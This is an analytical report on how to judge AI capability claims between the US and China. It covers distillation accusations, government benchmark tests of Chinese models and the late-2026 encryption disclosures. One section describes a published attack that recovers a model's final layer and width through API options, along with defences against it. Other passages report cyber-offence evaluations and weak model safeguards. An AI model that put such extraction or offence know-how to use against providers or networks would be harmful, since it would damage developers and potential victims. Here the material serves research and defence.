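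Some of these companies probably collected American models' answers on a large scale, since several developers report it and the accused haven't disputed the specifics. How much this improved their models is still unknown.

### Facts that an interface exposes

API customers can sometimes learn about the model itself as well as its behaviour. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20.

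The final layer turns a short list of internal numbers, whose length is the model's width, into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. A model with five tokens and a width of 2 produces five scores for each prompt, but all five are mixtures of the same two internal numbers. The scores for a third prompt will therefore be a combination of the scores for the first two. In a model with a width of 1,024, this happens after 1,024 prompts, so a tester can find the width by counting the prompts whose scores aren't combinations of earlier ones. OpenAI's API didn't display all the scores, but the researchers could work them out from options it offered customers.

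| OpenAI model | Width | Price of finding the width | Price of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (two versions) | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 and $800 | $2,000 and $8,000 (estimates) |

OpenAI had given permission for the experiment and confirmed that the widths were right. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers found the width but didn't extract the layer.

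The final layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, an open model the researchers used for practice, it has about 131 million weights (4,096 × 32,000), under 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the deeper layers, so nobody could build a working copy this way. The width is still a useful clue to a model's total size, and so to what it costs to run, which many developers keep secret.

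OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers discuss defences such as restricting certain options, adding noise to the scores and watching for suspicious queries. Such restrictions also hinder outside testers, who need token probabilities for tasks such as measuring perplexity. A developer could even mislead attackers. The researchers showed how to make GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, look like a model with a width of 1,024.

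### Publishing the recipe

DeepSeek deliberately gave away far more. Its R1 paper set out the GRPO formula, the reward rules, the order of the training stages and some failed approaches. Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, told Science News that "DeepSeek basically showed its hand" (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*). AI researcher Huan Sun told Scientific American that almost all of that year's reinforcement learning work on language models might have drawn on R1 in some way.

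The failures may be nearly as useful to a rival as the successes. If a laboratory has ten approaches to test at $1 million each, a paper that rules out three of them saves the laboratory $3 million, even if the paper doesn't identify the one that works.

Weights and papers benefit different rivals. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model's capability immediately and can see its dimensions, but can't recover the training data or the training steps. A paper describes the steps, but only laboratories with enough chips and skilled staff can follow them. A leading competitor with a better model of its own would have little use for R1's weights but might learn a lot from the paper, while a small company would gain more from the weights.

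A developer can prove what its model can do without publishing the training method. DeepSeek's scores would have been just as easy to check if it had released only the weights. DeepSeek needed the paper to support a different claim, that its method works and is cheap.

### Why catching up quickly doesn't prove copying

Epoch AI estimated in November 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 it put the average lag at around three months, but it used a different measure, so the two estimates aren't directly comparable. R1's four months fall between the two estimates, as do the seven to ten months by which Amodei thought DeepSeek-V3 trailed American models.

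People on both sides treat the time between American and Chinese releases as evidence about copying. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, US officials accused the company of distilling American models. Researchers objected that there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The Chinese Ministry of Commerce argued that the gap was so short that it counted against copying.

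Neither inference is strong. A laboratory can catch up quickly because it reads the same papers, started the same research earlier, or has just learned that the idea works. Suppose 80% of laboratories that copy catch up within six months, and 60% of those that don't copy do so too. A judge who starts with even odds should then raise the probability of copying only to

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.57.

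According to Anthropic, MiniMax started collecting answers from a new Claude model within a day of its release. This weakens the ministry's argument, which holds only if copying takes a long time.

Account records are much better evidence. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax launched the model it was training, and that the timing matched the company's public product plans. But such records show only that a company collected the answers. Finding out how much the answers helped would require seeing the training records, or training the same model with and without those answers.

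### Inspections that help an attacker

Governments worry more about evidence that would help an enemy attack them than about lost sales. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this worry is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement needs enough inspection to catch cheating, but the same inspection may reveal where a state's weapons are and how to destroy them. If catching cheating requires more inspection than a state can safely allow, the two sides won't reach a deal, even when both would gain from one. Their main case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Iraqi government feared that weapons inspectors' findings would help the United States attack it.

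An inspector who counts the chips in an AI data centre to check a claim about computing power also sees its power supply, its guards and perhaps its network, all of which would be useful to a saboteur. An evaluator who tests how well a laboratory protects its model weights will learn where that protection is weak.

The risk of revealing secrets to rivals depends on the method of inspection, so technology can reduce it. For a claim about a test score, a zero-knowledge proof can replace a visit to the data centre. It helps much less with a claim that a state has no secret data centre elsewhere, because the state chooses what the proof covers. Checking that kind of claim still requires people or satellites to search for hidden sites, and states fear these inspections most.

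### When to reveal a secret capability

A state with a secret capability has to decide whether to reveal it. Revealing it may deter an enemy, but it also lets the enemy start working on a defence. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Green and Long use Cold War cases to argue that the decision depends largely on how unique the capability is and how the enemy would probably respond. A state has less to lose by revealing a capability if it has others that do the same job, or if the enemy would struggle to counter it.

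Suppose a capability is worth 10 to a state in a war, and deterring the enemy in peacetime is worth 5. If knowing about the capability would let the enemy cancel 80% of its value, the state would lose 8 by revealing it and gain only 5, so it should keep the capability secret. If the enemy could cancel only 20%, the state would lose 2 and gain 5, so it should reveal the capability.

A single software flaw is an extreme case of the first kind, because one patch can make it worthless. A model that can find thousands of flaws is closer to the second, since patching a few leaves the ability intact. This suggests that a government with such a model could demonstrate it on flaws it can spare and keep the rest secret. A rival that sees the demonstration may reasonably conclude that there are more. The rival could also search its own software harder, which would reduce the value of the flaws the government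 kept secret.

### Secrets that leak anyway

Secrecy buys less than it appears to if rivals will soon find out regardless. Arrow's point about employees changing jobs applies to AI companies too. The revised R1 paper marks several contributors as having left DeepSeek's team. Theft is another route. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. Rivals also make the same discoveries independently. A second team found the API weakness that Carlini and colleagues exploited at about the same time, and an outsider needed only two months to reconstruct Google's secret quantum circuits. (These cases are a biased sample, since nobody hears about the secrets that stay secret.)

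The argument is fairly convincing for ideas. If rivals would work out a training method within six months anyway, a developer that publishes it today loses only six months of advantage. If each month of lead is worth 1, the loss is 6, however valuable the method is in the long run.

The chance that a training method will leak or be rediscovered is a poor argument for releasing weights. An employee can remember how a training method works but can't memorise 671 gigabytes of numbers, and a rival that discovers the same method still has to pay to train its own model.

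A well-funded rival with good researchers, or a government with spies, will probably learn a developer's secret long before a regulator or a customer does. A developer that withholds evidence to keep it from its strongest rivals may therefore mostly be keeping it from people who only want to check its claims.

### What each form of evidence reveals

A developer can stop giving access at any time, but people will still know what they have already learned. The table assumes that the developer keeps everything else secret.

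| Evidence | What a rival can learn | Who learns it first | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare announcement | That the feat may be possible | Everyone | No |
| Publicly checkable result | That the feat is possible, and the result itself | Everyone | No |
| Hash commitment | Little beyond the announcement until the developer reveals the file | Everyone | It can refuse to reveal the file, at a cost to its credibility |
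| Zero-knowledge proof | The proved fact, such as a score | Anyone who gets the proof | No |
| Test in sealed hardware | The score, and the weights if the protection fails | The evaluator, or whoever breaks into the chip | No |
| Public leaderboard | The score and some of the model's answers | The organiser and, on voting sites, the voters | It may be able to withdraw the model but not the answers |
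| Outside evaluation | The model's behaviour and, with deep access, methods and plans | The evaluator's staff | It can end access but not erase memories |
| Release to selected users | The model's behaviour | The chosen partners | It can end access but not recall the answers |
| Public API | Enough answers to train a copy, and sometimes internal facts | Any customer, including rivals who use resellers | It can close accounts but not recall the answers |
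| Open weights | The whole model, but not its training data or history | Anyone who downloads it | No |
| Published method | How to build a similar model | Everyone, though only some can afford to use it | No |

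## How governments test a rival country's models

To find out how capable a rival country's AI is, a government can download any open-weight model and test it. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within NIST, does this testing. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026, but its reports on Chinese models carry the older name. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tests Chinese models, sometimes jointly with CAISI.

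### Testing DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) tested the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. Its procedure would suit anyone who wants to check a claim about open weights:

1. Choose the tests before seeing any results. CAISI chose nine, covering cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.
2. Include questions that aren't public. CAISI used ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set and its own PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.
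3. Run the weights on servers the tester controls, with the settings the developer recommends.
4. Repeat one of the developer's published scores. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on the science test GPQA-Diamond, so a faulty set-up probably didn't cause the low scores elsewhere.
5. Give every model the same scaffold and the same budget.

The budget on PortBench and the cybersecurity test was a million "weighted" tokens per task. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a later report on another Chinese model, gives the weights. A token the model writes counts in full, and a token it reads counts for 23%, plus 2% each time the model processes it. An agent that wrote 300,000 tokens, read a million and processed those million 20 times would use 300,000 + 230,000 + 400,000 = 930,000 weighted tokens.

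The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved, or its average score on tests that give partial credit.

| Test | Public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | Yes | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench (software) | No | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | No | 79 | 63 | 46 |
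| FrontierScience | Yes | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Yes | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 99 | 94 | 96 |

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The choice of tests could explain the difference even if DeepSeek reported its results accurately. On CAISI's nine tests, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four, all in science or mathematics, and trailed it by 14 to 17 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek's report covered none of those three, and DeepSeek had no way to run PortBench.

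Readers have to take CAISI's word that it chose its tests in advance. Next time, CAISI could remove that doubt by publishing a hash of its list of tests before testing begins.

### How large the gap is

To combine the nine tests, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, each task has a difficulty, and the chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference:

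p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each of the five subject areas. CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.)

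GPT-5.5 got 1260 points and V4 Pro got 800, so on the same task GPT-5.5 has

10^((1260 − 800) / 400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

times the odds. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1, GPT-5.5's are 14, and GPT-5.5 solves the task 14/15 of the time, or about 93%. On a harder task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 61% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, which puts the true multiple somewhere between about 11 and 18 if the errors are independent.

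The 14-fold gap in odds applies to single tasks, and a test mixes easy tasks with hard ones, so the gap is consistent with the table, where GPT-5.5 leads by 39 points at most. Suppose V4 Pro solves the easier half of a test's tasks 90% of the time and the harder half 5% of the time, for a score of 47.5%. GPT-5.5 would solve the easier half about 99% of the time and the harder half about 43% of the time, for a score of 71%.

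The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, but this works poorly for a model that does well in mathematics and badly in cybersecurity. The estimate also depends on the mix of tests. Abstract reasoning made up a fifth of the total in May, although ARC-AGI-2 was the only current test of it. By July CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2 and added a second cybersecurity test, so its estimates for different models aren't strictly comparable.

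### Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2

CAISI had seen a similar pattern in November 2025, when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it judged the most capable Chinese model up to then. K2 Thinking scored 93.1% on SMT 2025, a little above GPT-5's 91.8%, but on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI completed its report on the model three weeks later. CAISI found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in cybersecurity to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

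CAISI seems to have tried to measure GLM-5.2 at its best. On the mathematics tests, it used a prompt from Z.ai, without which scores were 5–10% lower. It also ran the compressed version of the model that Z.ai appears to serve, after checking that this version reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores.

British testers got broadly similar results with different tests. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimates that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. UK AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten runs at a long simulated attack. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and nearly seven on the simulated attack. UK AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did not specifically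 optimise its set-up for them.

### Kimi K3, a week after launch

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment on 23 July and updated it in August. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the agencies ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". Without the weights, they presumably had to rely on Moonshot's servers, which would also have been a reason to hold back secret questions, since Moonshot could have seen them.

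One test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The other test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, and scores how far the model gets towards a working attack. A full exploit lets the attacker run any code on the target. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench scores.

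| | Leading US models (average) | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps completed in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Full exploits, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The difference between 0 and 20 is far too large to be luck, but smaller differences need more caution. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, two weeks earlier, gave the model 21.4% on ExploitBench instead of 24.4%. The weights hadn't changed, so the three-point difference must have come from chance or the test set-up.

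Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best US models did so in six and seven. K3 can therefore attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once it has initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, so it doesn't show that K3 could attack a well-protected network. The average number of steps completed is harder to interpret. UK AISI points out that a model may stall because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long plan going.

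In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the private evaluator Irregular also ranks K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 but records no verified solutions on its hardest set. Moonshot later released K3's weights (TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*), so anyone can now extend these tests.

The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain K3's weakness in cybersecurity. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn little about hacking. That's possible, but Kimi K2 Thinking had a similar weakness in 2025, and Chinese developers may have put more effort into other skills.

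### Why public rankings show a smaller gap

Chinese models look much closer to American ones on other measures. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, which put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's figure was about 3% by October and that Stanford's AI Index had measured 2.7% in March.

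These percentages measure something different from CAISI's eight-month figure, and CAISI's table can show a small gap or a large one depending on which tests are averaged. On the six public tests outside cybersecurity, GPT-5.5 averages 91.8% and V4 Pro 87.8%, a gap of 4 points. On the other three tests, GPT-5.5 averages 76% and V4 Pro about 41%, a gap of 35 points. Two models can't differ by much on a test where both score above 90%, so a ranking that contains many such tests will show a small gap even if the models are far apart on harder work.

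Part of the difference may arise because Chinese developers trained on the public questions, which would not have helped their models as much on the non-public tests. This doesn't explain all of it, because the largest gap is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public.

The best corroboration comes from China. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), told China Daily that Chinese models broadly matched their foreign rivals in basic capabilities but were weaker at difficult reasoning and tool use. Yu had no obvious reason to flatter American models, and the description fits CAISI's table well. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University estimated the overall gap at two to three months, close to what DeepSeek's figures implied.

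### Questions that only one side can see

Chinese researchers can rerun much of CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro, because the weights and seven of the nine tests are public. They can't rerun PortBench or the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, and V4 Pro did badly on both.

CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud APIs, so its secret test questions left its control only when it tested American models. There is no sign that an American company kept any of them, but a Chinese official could reasonably object that only American companies had the opportunity. CAISI could publish a hash of the PortBench questions now and reveal the questions when it retires the test. Chinese researchers could then check whether the questions were fair, though not whether anyone had leaked them.

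### A tester with an interest in the result

CAISI doesn't claim to be neutral. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists assessing "adversary" systems and helping to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards" among the center's tasks. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

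It's less clear which way this interest would bias the results. An official who wants to celebrate American leadership would like a large gap, while one who wants more money or tighter export controls might prefer a small and shrinking one. In a report, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used China's rapid progress to argue that the Commerce Department should assess every major Chinese model within 72 hours of release. Huxiu published a Chinese translation, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). Its headline presents the report as a rare American admission of losing ground, and an editor's note warns that the report doesn't represent objective facts.

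(A 72-hour deadline would also have made the Kimi K3 problem worse. Moonshot's planned release of the weights was 11 days after the launch, so testers would always have had to use somebody else's servers.)

CAISI appears to have reported its scores honestly. It has published results that are unwelcome to the US government, including the finding that V4 Pro was often cheaper than a comparable American model. UK AISI's similar estimates also support the scores, though Britain is an American ally and the two agencies share some testing software.

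The greater risk is that the government chooses which scores to publish. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed a June report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments still came out in July. But according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, the centre has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and informally reports to a White House office. It still issues draft guidance on how to test AI, and NIST is taking comments on that guidance until February 2027.

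The Kimi K3 assessment appears to be the most recent that either agency has published on a Chinese model. There is therefore no public official assessment of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which came out in September and was the most-used model on the platform OpenRouter in early October.

### A comparison with one cheap model

CAISI's finding on price depended heavily on which US model it used for comparison. CAISI excluded every US model that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more.

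On UK AISI's short cyber tasks, V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5. At advertised prices, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task on those that both models solved every time, about 45 times as much as V4 Pro, which cost $0.28.

CAISI's filter makes sense for a customer who wants the cheapest adequate model and would not consider Opus 4.5 if GPT-5.4 mini were good enough. It is less helpful for comparing Chinese and American prices in general. The filter also used the price per token, but a model with a higher price per token can be cheaper per task if it needs fewer tokens.

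The same token budget costs different amounts on different models, which also complicates the capability results. UK AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run of its network attack cost $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4 Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus run, which would help if V4 Pro's failures were partly due to chance.

### What China can test

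American developers let US agencies test versions of their closed models without the outer safeguards, such as filters that block hacking requests. A Chinese tester would have to use the public version, if it could get an account, and would probably underestimate the model's capabilities. The US government can therefore measure both countries' released models fairly well, while China's government can do so only for its own.

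The full-strength scores also overstate what ordinary users can get from American models. GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of ten ExploitBench tasks, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. An attacker might therefore get more help from a weaker Chinese model than from a stronger American one with its filters on.

Chinese institutes don't appear to publish comparable tests of American models. CAICT, the institute Yu once led, mostly tests Chinese models for safety. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes CAICT's July 2025 assessment of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). CAICT rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable, but mostly didn't reveal which model got which rating. For the 2026 round, it invited Chinese companies to register their models and promised to issue certificates and publish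 the results.

China Daily, a state newspaper, relied on three organizations outside China (Bloomberg Intelligence, Stanford and Artificial Analysis) for the size of the gap with the United States. Chinese agencies may test American models in secret. They could also test an American open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, as thoroughly as CAISI tested V4 Pro, but gpt-oss is well behind the best American models. In CAISI's 2025 tests, it scored 42% on a set of real software flaws, compared with 66% for GPT-5.

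## Judging a claim when the evidence is withheld

In late 2026, AI companies found weaknesses in encryption and told the public almost nothing about them. Governments couldn't download the companies' private models, and outsiders couldn't check discoveries that the companies wouldn't describe. For about twelve days, outsiders had to form a view from rumours, published papers, official warnings and press reports. These came from people who had seen very different amounts of the evidence.

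### Rumours, then four published papers

On 25 November Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote on his blog that AI laboratories almost certainly had at least one major result in cryptography. He had heard this from several sources. *AI破解重要加密算法传闻搅动密码学界* (科技日报, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, traces the story. On 27 November, Aaronson wrote that he had solid information about one theoretical breakthrough, which didn't threaten any system in use. He had heard many other rumours, some of them alarming if true. In *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026), he admits that he can't trace the "chain of custody" of those rumours.

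The most popular rumour was that a laboratory had broken 2,048-bit RSA. Elon Musk posted that he had heard it from several people. His post is weak evidence unless those people had separate sources. They may all have read the same posts.

Charles Hoskinson was one of many cryptographers who knew about the theoretical result in advance. He published a hash of the paper's title, apparently without adding a random string, and Michael DeBono recovered the title by having AI models guess plausible wordings.

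Anthropic published the result on 30 November, in one of four papers by an internal research version of Claude. The papers concern lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards for encryption and signatures meant to withstand quantum computers, use lattices with a repeating structure that keeps the keys short. One paper describes how a quantum computer could exploit that structure, while the other three support the security of lattice systems.

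The work needed for the attack grows quasi-polynomially with the size of the problem, n, which is much slower than exponential growth. If n is 1,024, the quasi-polynomial formula n^(log₂ n) gives 2^100, while the exponential formula 2^n gives 2^1024. But this advantage appears only for very large keys, because the attack also requires a huge fixed amount of work. In *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), a panel of cryptographers estimates that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations, even against the weakest version of the standards. Older attacks need far fewer operations but are also impractical.

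That panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, has 21 members and read the results before publication. Anthropic also released Lean proofs. At that point only AI models had compared the formal statements with the papers, the step Buzzard thinks needs a person. But any cryptographer, including a Chinese one, could now make the comparison.

### Warnings that named no algorithm

On 2 December the NSA, the US government's code-making and code-breaking agency, announced in a joint statement with two other cybersecurity offices that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, notes that the agency identified neither the companies nor the algorithms. The agency also didn't say whether the discoveries went beyond what was already public,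 so a reader that day could reasonably have thought the statement referred to the lattice papers.

The headline *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) goes well beyond the wording of the NSA's warning. Experts quoted the next day in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

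Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA, in its guidance for sensitive networks, told operators to remove several algorithms, some of which also protect websites and cryptocurrencies. The NSA had never approved any of these algorithms for those networks, so being on the list doesn't mean an algorithm is broken. The NSA also suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. It probably wouldn't recommend that if it expected all RSA to be broken soon, so the guidance is mild evidence against the most popular rumour.

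On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that there was a separate discovery about other algorithms in use, and that it was both "new" and "valid". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. He referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA, so he confirmed that it was valid without confirming whether AI had contributed to it.

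Two days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found the weaknesses the NSA meant while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates. They also did not say whether both had found the same weakness or how much of the work the models had done.

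### What an agency's word is worth

The public had three kinds of evidence for the companies' claim: agencies able to judge the claim had endorsed it, two competitors agreed on it, and the companies were taking expensive steps consistent with it.

Suppose a reader gives a 0.3 probability to the claim that AI companies have found a real weakness in encryption now in use. The reader thinks the NSA would publicly endorse such a claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.05 if it were false. After the endorsement, the reader's belief should be

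0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.89.

A second reader, perhaps in a rival government, fears a bluff and thinks the NSA would endorse a false claim half the time. For this reader, the same endorsement gives

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.44.

The two readers agree about the NSA's competence and disagree only about its honesty. Their figures are illustrative, but there are arguments for both. The US government wants to look like the leader in AI, and it was already pushing agencies to replace old encryption. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) had set an accelerated schedule for them in June, so officials had a reason to raise an alarm whether or not the findings were impressive. But the NSA also spies on foreign communications, and a false alarm that persuaded other countries to upgrade their encryption would make that spying harder. This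 is a good reason to put the chance of a bluff below 0.5.

The 0.9 is also debatable, because an agency that spies might keep quiet about a real weakness so that it can use it. If the agency would endorse a true claim only 40% of the time, its endorsement would raise the first reader's belief to 0.77 instead of 0.89. Its silence would also be weaker evidence against the claim, lowering the belief from 0.3 to 0.21 instead of 0.04.

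Britain's endorsement adds less than a second independent opinion would, because the NCSC heard about the discovery from its American partner. Whitehouse didn't say whether British mathematicians had repeated the work. If the NCSC had examined the claim on its own and was as reliable as the NSA, the first reader's belief would rise from 0.89 to 0.99. If the NCSC would go along with a false American claim half the time, the belief would rise only to 0.93. A reader who thinks Britain would repeat an American bluff as readily as the truth should stay at 0.44.

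All these figures apply only to the narrow claim that the weakness is real. Neither agency endorsed the claim that anyone can now read encrypted messages, and both played down the danger.

### Two competitors and an expensive promise

Competitors usually have good reason to expose each other's exaggerations, so if OpenAI alone had vouched for a discovery by Anthropic, that would have been strong evidence. A joint statement is weaker because both companies look more capable if people believe it. The companies also consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when, so their statement isn't fully independent of the NSA's. Nor is an earlier statement in which eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the NSA's advice. Tangermann observes that it closely echoed the agency's language.

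Both companies also promised to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. Moving that early would be a costly signal. Suppose a company that had found a serious weakness would move early with probability 0.8, and one that hadn't would still do so with probability 0.3 because of quantum computers or government pressure. A completed move would then raise the suspicious reader's belief from 0.44 to 0.67.

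In early December it was still only a promise. Outsiders will be able to check part of it, because anyone who connects to a company's website can see which encryption the site offers. They can't see the company's internal systems, which are probably the expensive part.

The companies could have offered better evidence by publishing hash commitments, or perhaps a zero-knowledge proof like Google's, though readers would probably have needed to know which algorithm the proof concerned. They could also have let the Cryptography Incident Review Group read the findings in confidence. Its members come from several countries, and some readers would trust them more than any intelligence agency.

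### How serious is the threat?

The official messages differed in tone, and in how quickly they wanted people to act:

| Source | On the danger | On timing |
|---|---|---|
| NSA and two other US offices, 2 December | No "immediate and widespread threat" | Upgrade "expeditiously" |
| NSA alone, 2 December | Adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later | The most sensitive networks should "immediately accelerate" |
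| NCSC, 3 December | "No immediate threat" | Highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, as before |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | Not an immediate threat to the public | Their own systems by the first half of 2027 |

The phrase "immediate and widespread" leaves room for a threat that is immediate but narrow. Investors seem to have assumed the worst, and Bitcoin fell to a two-year low on 3 December. By the weekend a US official was assuring reporters that "The world is not ending" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, *The world is not ending*, 2026).

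Some of the differences make sense because the messages were for different people. Suppose a military network will take four years to upgrade and carries plans that must stay secret for 20 years after that. An enemy who records its traffic now will benefit from any attack that becomes practical within 24 years. If a shop takes as long to upgrade but its customers' card numbers expire after three years, only an attack within seven years matters. The NSA can therefore tell people who run military networks to hurry while the NCSC tells the public not to worry about their bank accounts.

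A weakness can also be real without being usable. Suppose an algorithm takes 2^112 steps to break, like RSA-2048, and a new method reduces that to 2^90. An attack would then need four million times less work, which would shock cryptographers. But it would still take about 65,000 times as much work as factoring RSA-260, or around $27 billion at Lu's reported cost. Nobody outside the small group with access knows whether the secret findings resemble this example, but it shows that "valid", "not an immediate threat" and "upgrade now" could all be honest descriptions of one discovery.

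It would also fit a report from 6 December. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) wrote for the news site Axios that the laboratories hadn't cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This is a weaker kind of claim than the one in the joint statement because it predicts the result of a computation that nobody has run.

### A request to stop

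VandeHei also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The administration then asked them to pause the work, partly for fear that China might steal it, but VandeHei wasn't sure that all of them had complied. According to *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026), Reuters reported the same day that all three had paused at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November.

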